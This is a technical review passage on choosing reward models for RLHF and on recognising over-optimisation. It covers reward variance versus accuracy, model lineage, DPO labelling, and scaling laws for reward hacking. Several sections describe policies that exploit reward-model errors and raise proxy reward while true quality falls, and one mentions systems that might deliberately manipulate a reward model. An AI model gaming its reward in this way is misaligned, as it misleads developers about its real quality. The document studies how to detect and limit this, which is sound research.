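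where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is that of the reward model's scores under the starting policy. The constant depends on the size of the gain, β, the maximum response length and the policy's network. The proof shows that when the variance is low the gradient is small, and so are the higher derivatives, which means that the gradient can't quickly grow back.

For the two reward models above, the bound is 7.4 times (the cube root of 400) as high for the second as for the first, but the actual slowdown is larger. The second model's scores are 0.05 times the first's, plus a constant, so without a KL penalty and with a small fixed learning rate, every gain takes exactly 20 times as long. With the penalty at β = 1, the small gaps between the second model's scores also leave the optimal policy close to the reference policy.

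Normalising the scores would make these two reward models identical, and GRPO does this automatically when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing variances. Even then, a reward model can have low variance if its scores differ widely between some responses but barely between those the policy actually gives. Scaling up all the scores does not easily fix this, because it also scales up the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In Razin and colleagues' preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the results.

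Variance also depends on the policy. For a policy that answers B 96 per cent of the time and A and C 2 per cent each, the original scores of 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of only 0.04. Razin and colleagues prove that, as a result, two equally good starting policies can need different reward models. They also prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes progress arbitrarily slow, while a model that gets nearly every pair wrong can make it fast. The inaccurate model scores one good response much higher than all the others and ranks the rest in the wrong order, so with 100 possible responses its accuracy could be as low as 2 per cent.

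These last two proofs assume that every response has its own adjustable weight, and all the proofs assume exact gradients. The main theorem gives only a lower bound on training time, so it doesn't guarantee that high variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025), a study of reasoning over images and text, provides part of that guarantee. It proves that for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance on the prompt. But this is improvement in the training reward, so it means better responses only if the reward scores are accurate.

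### Accuracy and variance in real training

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy. For a sixth, they compressed ArmoRM's scores but preserved their order, which made it perfectly accurate with low variance.

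| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward model, whose scores were squeezed close together, raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the gold reward. After one pass, the rise in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

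The negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to optimise, so they don't show that accuracy does harm. Among the five learned models, on-policy accuracy and variance fall together, so the results can't show which of the two mattered. The evidence against relying on off-policy accuracy is stronger, since the learned model with the highest off-policy accuracy had the lowest variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy. Razin and colleagues report that such models worked poorly for training policies.

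In longer runs, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on a learned reward model than when it was trained on the gold reward itself. It could also fall as the policy exploited errors in the learned model's scores, which researchers call reward hacking. Policies trained on more accurate models usually reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. High variance therefore helps most in a short run, and the harm from inaccuracy appears later.

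The researchers then tried four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The reward models scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on the original RewardBench. The best choice differed between policies and was not always the most accurate model. The lowest-scoring model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in gold reward.

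### Errors that matter and errors that don't

A single accuracy figure also counts all ranking errors equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Razin, sorts errors by their effect on policy gradient. An error usually does no harm if the response's score is still below the policy's average. In the three-response example, the average starts at 0.6, so scoring A at −3 instead of 0 would still push the policy away from A, only harder. Errors on very improbable responses also do little harm, because each response's push is proportional to its probability. This protection is temporary, because in the paper's theorem the probability below which an error is negligible shrinks exponentially with training time.

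Some errors can even speed up training. Suppose the scores 0, 1 and 2 are all correct, so C is the best response. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, B at first gets a slightly larger push than C because it is four times as common, and its probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.6 before it starts to fall. A reward model that wrongly scored B at 0 would move the policy directly towards C. The gold reward would rise more slowly at first but reach 1.5 in about two thirds of the time. The same reward model would be a bad choice for best-of-n whenever the sample contained B but not C.

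Shang and colleagues used these ideas to build versions of ranking accuracy that account for how much each error harms training. In tests on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the new measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes weak. Their theory covers a single prompt and a simple kind of policy, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for choosing between two particular reward models.

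### When the reward model comes from another lineage

Malik and colleagues made the largest comparison of reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in use. They first tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling, with answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not on preferences. Average benchmark score and average best-of-16 performance had a correlation of 0.87.

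They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before training, and the DPO version of Tülu 3 averaged 60.3. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below average different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
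| The same, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the first nine reward models, a 19-point difference in benchmark score made almost no difference to PPO performance. The best policy, which scored 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score in that group. Ivison and colleagues had likewise found small gains from better reward models on Tülu 2. The benchmark was useful for excluding very bad reward models but could not separate decent ones from good ones.

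The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct barely improved the policy, although they performed best in best-of-16 selection from that policy's answers. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B come from the same pretrained model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. However, all three of these reward models shared one starting model, and reward models with other mismatched lineages might do better or worse.

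Nobody has yet shown why lineage matters. In a separate test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives. PPO might therefore have pushed Tülu's answers toward a Llama-like style rather than better content. Low reward variance on Tülu's answers is another possible cause, but the study does not report variances. It also reports the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, which can hide a later decline.

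They recommend applying a leading reward model's data and settings to a checkpoint from the policy's own lineage, rather than downloading the leading model itself. In their experiments with 120 new reward models, combining two preference datasets gave better average scores than either alone for every base model where they tried all three options. A second pass through the data sometimes helped, although the usual practice is to stop after one. Skills also carried over from the starting model, so reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct were especially good at maths. A developer with a Tülu policy would have to weigh that skill against the change of lineage, and the PPO results suggest that lineage matters more.

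### Why accuracy predicted well in another study

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different popular reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, they compared the trained models' ratings with 12 measures of the reward models. Accuracy on a set of human preferences best predicted the ratings. The correlation reached 0.80 when they used each reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy.

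Frick and colleagues trained their policies with DPO rather than PPO, which explains much of the difference. For each of 8,000 prompts, they sampled 16 responses from the starting policy, then used the highest-scoring one as the preferred response and one at a randomly chosen rank as the rejected response. As in iterative DPO, only the order of the scores affected the pairs, so reward variance could not affect the outcome. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require a reward model with different properties.

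Among the strong reward models in their study, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the final ratings, so the study doesn't support choosing by just any accuracy score. The reward model with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-rated of the nine policies, at 1172, compared with 1178 for the starting policy and 1216 for the best trained policy. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only nine reward models and each rating had a margin of error of about 10 points. Still, the 44-point gap between the best and worst trained policies is wide enough to show that the choice of reward model as labeller matters for DPO. With a gap of that size, people would choose the better policy's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

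### What each use needs

The requirements follow from how each method uses the scores. Best-of-n returns a response when the sample contains it and contains nothing ranked higher. If F is the total reference probability of all responses ranked at or below a given response, and G is the same total without that response, the chance of returning it is

Fⁿ − Gⁿ.

In the example, the order of A and B matters only when the sample contains no C. This becomes rare as n grows, so with large samples only the order at the top matters. Razin and colleagues note that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal.

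A reward model that labels pairs for DPO has to rank the two responses in each pair correctly. If the developer pairs the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one, the model only has to get those extremes right, whereas random pairs require it to rank responses correctly across the full range of scores. Policy gradient uses the difference between each response's score and the average, so the reward model has to get both the order and the spread of scores right, including on responses that become common only during training.

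| Use | What affects the result | Effect of shrinking every gap to a twentieth | Most damaging kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Which sample has the highest score | None | A bad response ranked at the top |
| DPO labels | The order within each pair | None | The same wrong order in many pairs |
| PPO without normalisation, RLOO | The size of every gap | Slower training and, at fixed β, a weaker optimum | A high score for a bad response that the policy can learn to give |
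| GRPO | Gaps relative to the group's spread | None | As for PPO, and small meaningless gaps between equally good responses |

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives an example in which best-of-n performance did not predict how well a reward model would work with PPO. Three of its reward models, all built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, did about equally well in best-of-n. But when each was used to train a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO, two of the three policies quickly degraded through reward hacking.

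### How good a labeller DPO needs

If DPO needs only the right order, a weak labeller might be enough, provided that its errors are random. With many labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward between two responses equals the log odds of a correct label. This gap is 1.39 for a labeller who is right 80 per cent of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60 per cent. Random errors shrink the gap but don't reverse it unless the labeller is worse than chance.

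Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took this idea further by removing the labeller. The original recipe for Tülu 3's preference data used large models to write the responses and GPT-4o to score them, and the scoring alone cost about $10,000. The new recipe used responses from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and always labelled them as better than responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Tülu 3 8B SFT, trained with DPO on these pairs, matched the original Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks, even though the 3-billion-parameter model was no stronger than the policy being trained.

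The researchers call the difference in quality within a pair its delta, and argue that DPO learns more from the delta than from the quality of the preferred response. They show this clearly with a feature that is easy to count, bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer, and they trained it in several ways on responses with only two or three.

| Training | Preferred response | Rejected response | Headings per answer afterwards |
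|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3 headings | None | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |

The model trained with DPO to prefer three headings to two ended up writing 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. It had learned to favour more headings and went far beyond either example. This is how weak data can improve a stronger model, but it can also amplify a labeller's biases. If a labeller consistently prefers the longer or more flattering answer, DPO can make the model's answers far longer or more flattering than any in the dataset.

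Preference pairs still have to be ranked in the right order. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model, its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the same pairs reversed, the average fell to 63.2. In larger-scale experiments, they also found that the preferred responses must not be much worse than what the policy already writes. Above that threshold, the size of the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses mattered most.

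These results are compatible with the large differences between labellers that Frick and colleagues found. Geng and colleagues took the two responses in each pair from models of different ability, so a crude rule that prefers the larger model's response could order most pairs. Frick and colleagues drew all 16 responses from one model, so the ordering depended on the reward model. A developer who uses the policy's own samples, as in iterative DPO, therefore needs a better labeller than a developer who pairs responses from a stronger and a weaker model. The size rule also can't be used for PPO, because it can't score new responses from the policy, and it works only for qualities that improve with model size.

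### Scalar, generative and rubric-based reward models

Most reward models described so far are scalar, meaning they output a single number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a judgement, often with reasons. It can compare several responses at once or rate each separately. A rubric-based reward model checks a response against a list of criteria and adds up the results. The checker can be a generative model.

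In best-of-n and DPO labelling, the choice between scalar and generative models depends mainly on accuracy and cost. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, led Malik and colleagues' benchmark in 2025 with a score of 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more general model used as a judge, scored 79.5. Gemini was better at maths (89.8 against 77.6) but worse at detecting off-topic answers (80.5 against 98.4). Generative judges can also favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so users should shuffle the order.

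Policy gradient needs numbers with some spread, and this is harder for generative models. When Malik and colleagues asked them to rate responses from 1 to 10, they often gave several responses to a prompt the same rating. If all the responses in a group are tied, RLOO and GRPO learn nothing from their scores. *EnGRICH* (2026) avoids this by running a tournament. The generative model compares responses in pairs, and a response drops out after two losses. With K responses, the one at rank ρ receives a reward of

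1 − (ρ − 1) / (K − 1).

Four responses ranked without ties receive 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so the spread is always large. But the rewards don't reflect how far apart the responses are in quality, and four equally good ones would receive the same spread. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has the same weakness. The tournament also takes a lot of compute. Eight responses need 14 or 15 comparisons, because seven of them must each lose twice, and the generative model must write a judgement for every comparison, whereas a scalar model would need only eight quick scores.

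A generative reward model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) compared two ways of testing such models on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. Plain accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the policies trained with those models. A stricter measure, which also checks whether the stated reasons are sound, correlated at 0.95. The accuracies all lay between about 73 and 76 per cent, which is too little variation to predict much, and accuracy might do better across a wider range of models. Even so, the reasons clearly contained information that the final choices did not.

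A rubric is a natural way to add variation to pass-or-fail scores. Suppose a policy passes a single check 90 per cent of the time. In 66 per cent of groups of four, all the responses get the same result, so the scores provide no signal. With five independent criteria, each passed 90 per cent of the time, all four responses get the same total score in only 13 per cent of groups. In practice criteria overlap, so the benefit will be smaller. A rubric also gives no reward for qualities outside its criteria, and a policy may learn to satisfy only the wording of each criterion.

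Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, show what a reward model can miss when it doesn't have the relevant criteria. They had a language model write one answer that met a particular user's rubric and another that avoided it. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the rubric the preferred answers averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Without the rubric or the user's history, the best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer in at most 75.9 per cent of pairs in any subject area. Generative models had no consistent advantage over scalar ones. InternLM2-7B-Reward, an older scalar model, beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two of the three areas and the 20-billion-parameter model from its own family in all three. The researchers used rubrics to build and judge answers, not as a training reward,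 so their results don't show how well a rubric would work for training a policy.

Larger scalar reward models often improve policy-gradient training, though their benchmark scores may not reflect this. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of several sizes in otherwise similar training. The policy trained with the largest, which had 72 billion parameters, did best on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, and its accuracy on competition maths was about 3 per cent higher than with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when trained with the smaller model, but answer length stayed much more stable with the larger one. Most of the reward models scored above 90 on the original RewardBench, and small differences above that level did not predict better policies.

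### A selection procedure

The evidence supports testing a few candidate reward models on the policy's own responses before starting a full training run. Benchmarks can narrow the list, but they aren't enough to choose the final one for policy gradient.

1. Decide how the scores will be used, and fix the starting policy and the training prompts. A change in any of these can change which reward model is best.
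2. For best-of-n, shortlist models that do well in the relevant part of a benchmark, such as maths or factual accuracy. For DPO with pairs from a stronger and a weaker model, first check whether the source of each response is already a good enough label. For policy gradient, train at least one candidate from the policy's own lineage, using the recipe of a leading model and prompts like those planned for training.
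3. Sample about 16 responses to each of several hundred training prompts, and have people or a trusted check label some pairs. With 500 independent pairs, an accuracy near 65 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, so smaller differences between candidates are probably noise. Look at the weakest category of prompt as well as the average.
4. Measure what the chosen method will use. For best-of-n, this is the true quality of the top-scoring response as n increases. For DPO, it is the accuracy on pairs built exactly as in training. For policy gradient, put the candidates on a common scale, then measure the variance of their scores on each prompt and count the groups with tied scores.
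5. Remove inaccurate candidates before comparing variance. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance in Razin and colleagues' tests and still failed to produce the best policy.
6. Run short pilots with the two or three remaining candidates. Save several checkpoints from each, and judge them by something other than the reward model that trained them.
7. Repeat the accuracy and variance measurements on fresh samples when the policy has changed substantially. If accuracy has dropped, collect new labels on those samples before continuing.

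## Recognising over-optimisation

A policy is over-optimised once further training raises its proxy reward but no longer raises its gold reward. In the three-response example, this happens as β falls and the optimal policy moves further from the reference policy.

| β | KL divergence | Probability of A | Probability of C | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward (the probability of B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
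| Reference policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 1.93 | 0.07 |

As β falls, a response gains probability if its proxy score is above the policy's current average and loses it if its score is below. The average starts at 0.6, so B (score 1) and C (score 2) both gain probability at first, while A loses it. C's gains raise the average to 1 at β = 1.24, where B stops gaining and the gold reward peaks at 0.472. The KL divergence at that point is only 0.17. As β falls further, B loses probability to C.

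Over-optimisation has already begun as β falls from 2 to 1, because C's probability rises from 0.19 to 0.32 even though the gold reward hardly changes. If the reward model had scored C correctly, the gold reward would have kept rising, reaching 0.97 at β = 0.25.

### The first systematic measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judges would have had to label far too many responses, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter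 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes to a policy, the reward grows in proportion to the size of the change and the KL divergence in proportion to its square, so d puts the two on a similar scale. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone:

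KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. Two simple curves fitted the gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average:

- best-of-n: d (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d (a − b·log d)

A larger a makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger b makes it turn down sooner. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and a gold reward of 1.36. With b = 0.4, it peaks at a divergence of 20 and a reward of 1.79. Reducing b by a fifth here raises the peak by about a third and lets the policy move much further before the gold reward declines.

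The researchers chose these formulas by trying several, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence for them. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they chose it using samples of up to 1,000 responses and it still fitted when they later sampled up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rose roughly linearly with d.

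### What moves the peak

With both methods, b fell as the proxy reward model grew, smoothly enough to predict the peak for a given size. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every size, so a larger reward model helped almost entirely by making the peak later and higher.

More preference data also helped, but a and b changed less regularly with the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons lowered the test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, whereas a single pass through 8,000 lowered it to 0.655 (guessing gives 0.693). Larger models needed as much data as smaller ones to pass this threshold, though Gao and colleagues note that other, internal results contradicted this finding.

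Policy size had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same. Because only two policy sizes were compared, this is weak evidence about much larger models.

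PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and for the same amount of over-optimisation. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, while PPO builds each update on the last. The two methods looked more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it eventually reached a higher one.

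In separate runs with a KL penalty, the penalty acted like early stopping. A stronger penalty stopped the policy at a lower KL divergence but did not increase the gold reward at a given divergence. It did increase the proxy reward there, which widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Why the gold reward falls

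Random error in the reward model would not by itself make the gold reward fall. Suppose that each proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score then rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy score:

variance of gold scores / (variance of gold scores + variance of errors).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. Training is less efficient than it looks, but further training never does harm.

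A fall requires either errors with heavier tails than a normal distribution or errors that grow as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues think the second is the main cause. For example, if longer answers were always better in the preference data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They associate b with failures of this kind on unfamiliar text, and attribute the difference between a and the slope of the proxy reward to noise. The fitted curves are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. C's inflated score in the example is also a failure on unfamiliar text, since few of the reward model's training pairs contain C.

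### What a synthetic gold model cannot show

Experimenters usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains this as a way to imitate human preferences, which are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. But the gold model is still a reward model, so it may share errors with the proxy, particularly if both come from the same family, as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If a gold model also scored C at 2, the measured gold reward in the example would rise to 1.93 while true quality fell to 0.07, and the experiment would show no over-optimisation.

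One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows how imperfect the gold scores can be. The prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 returned one about a pothole that damages passing vehicles, which scored 0.55. Results on a single prompt are far more erratic than the averages, but here the gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge, though it is the worse answer.

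The set-up also leaves out mistakes in human labels, such as when a labeller prefers an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and they caution that their curves may not hold for systems that are.

### Decline without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO can over-optimise even though it never queries a separate reward model. They compared DPO with IPO, which in their version pulls the gap in implicit reward within each preference pair toward 1, and with SLiC, which stops pushing the gap wider once it reaches 1. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 Turbo then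 compared the models' summaries of 256 other posts with the summaries in the dataset.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 1-billion-parameter models began to decline almost immediately and did worst overall. The larger models declined less, and the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. DPO and SLiC behaved much alike, and both showed similar declines with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on dialogue.

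Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as their curve, so the results support d as a measure of distance more than they support the logarithm in the formula.

The decline can begin early. In runs with a small β, which allows a large KL divergence, the best checkpoint usually came after only a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 pairs. Each run made a single pass through the dataset, so repeated training on the same examples can't be the cause.

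The timing of DPO's decline is hard to compare with PPO's, but the causes can be compared. The two methods use KL divergence differently, and the best stopping point in Ivison and colleagues' long PPO run depended on the benchmark. PPO's gold reward falls once the policy reaches responses that the reward model scores inaccurately, and a better reward model postpones this. DPO has no external score to check the responses its policy drifts toward.

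Rafailov and colleagues attributed the problem to the loss not determining how much probability goes to responses outside the preference pairs, as in the earlier example with only A–B pairs. To see which solutions training reaches, they trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three options at each step. The network first imitated three paths, then learned from one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the pair. Repeated DPO runs distributed that probability differently, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine where it goes.

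They also suggest why a small β makes the problem worse. As β shrinks, the implicit value of an opening token approaches the score of its best continuation alone. In the two-token version of the example, the value of the opening that B and C share rises from 1.30 at β = 1 to 1.62 at β = 0.25, and approaches 2, C's inflated score, as β approaches 0. One overrated continuation can then largely determine which opening is chosen, even if that continuation never appeared in the training pairs. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't separate it from the other one.

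### Loss, accuracy and length in DPO runs

The metrics that a DPO run reports by default were poor indicators of over-optimisation. The win rate was almost unrelated to the training loss or to how accurately the implicit reward ranked preference pairs. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

A fall in the probability of the preferred responses was not a reliable sign of over-optimisation. Win rates at first improved as that probability fell and got worse only later. Some fall is expected, because the reference policy has usually been trained to imitate the preferred responses, so almost any move away from it makes them less likely.

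Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much response length alone explained the variation in implicit reward. It explained more for weaker models, and more when β kept the policy close to the reference policy. They suggest that a model relies on the simplest feature available when it has limited capacity or must stay close to the reference policy. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent the decline in win rate, so length was only one of the features that training exploited. The corrected models also did worse than the uncorrected ones at low KL divergence.

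### Repeated rounds of reward-model training

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar responses, an obvious remedy is to collect labels on those responses and train it again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward rises by

b·d·log k.

Going from one stage to two adds 0.69 b·d, while going from three to four adds 0.29 b·d. The calculation assumes that a and b are the same in every stage and that the distances covered in each stage can be added together.

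Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and their gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they used the latest policy to generate pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, labelled the pairs with the gold model, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

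In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. When each round restarted from the original policy, the fourth-round gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on data pooled from all rounds worked best. Most methods gained little after the third round, as Gao and colleagues' formula would suggest, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

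Pooling gives the last reward model four times as much data, so the comparison is unfair. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, so the source of the responses mattered as well as the amount of data. The first reward model may have been unusually weak, since 1,000 comparisons is below the threshold of 2,000 that Gao and colleagues observed in different models. A developer who starts with far more data can expect a milder collapse and probably a smaller gain from further rounds.

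The starting point for each round mattered just as much. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, its mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a retrained reward model. They attribute this to falling entropy, which means the policy's answers had become less varied. PPO can learn only from responses the policy still produces, so a policy that rarely gives good answers has little to learn from. Starting from a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the most over-optimised runs did not recover.

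This qualifies Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that each stage begins where the previous one stopped. Starting there might work if every stage stopped before the gold reward fell, but Wolf and colleagues ran each stage for a fixed number of steps, so some policies were already damaged when the next stage began.

### How much optimisation the data can support

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers, then tried best-of-n at many values of n and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also reweighted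 the same answers by the exponential of their proxy scores, which approximates the optimal policy for different values of β.

Their theory treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, the gain in gold reward is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from how far the policy may move, and the second from how much the comparisons can reveal about which responses are good. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), moving further can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten times as much data supports an increase of only about 2.3 in KL divergence. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by a little over a third.

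The measured peaks followed this pattern closely. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, while M itself explained 57 per cent. Log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, the square root had a small but statistically significant advantage. The experiment shows that returns diminish steeply with more data, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula.

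Developers can't read a safe KL divergence directly from the formula, because p is unknown and real scores are not normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, so the effect of more comparisons includes the effect of more varied prompts. They left updating a policy's parameters and using human judges to future work. PPO uses KL divergence much less efficiently than best-of-n, so a KL limit estimated from best-of-n would probably be too strict for PPO.

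### Signs to watch during training

The clearest sign of over-optimisation is a proxy reward that keeps rising while the policy's win rate under an independent judge does not. The judge should be a person, or a model from a different family that was not used in training, and should compare answers to prompts held back from training. With only 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, so a fall of 2 or 3 points between checkpoints may be chance. A developer who tests many checkpoints and keeps the one the judge rates best is also optimising against the judge, and should confirm the result with fresh prompts or a different judge.

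An AI judge used for evaluation may share the reward model's blind spots. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that when AI judges supply the preference labels, their biases pass into the reward and the policy can learn to exploit them. Evaluating the policy with the same judge would hide the problem. One precaution is to report each judge's results separately. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives policies trained with online DPO a separate Elo ranking for each evaluator, which shows whether a policy's lead depends on one evaluator.

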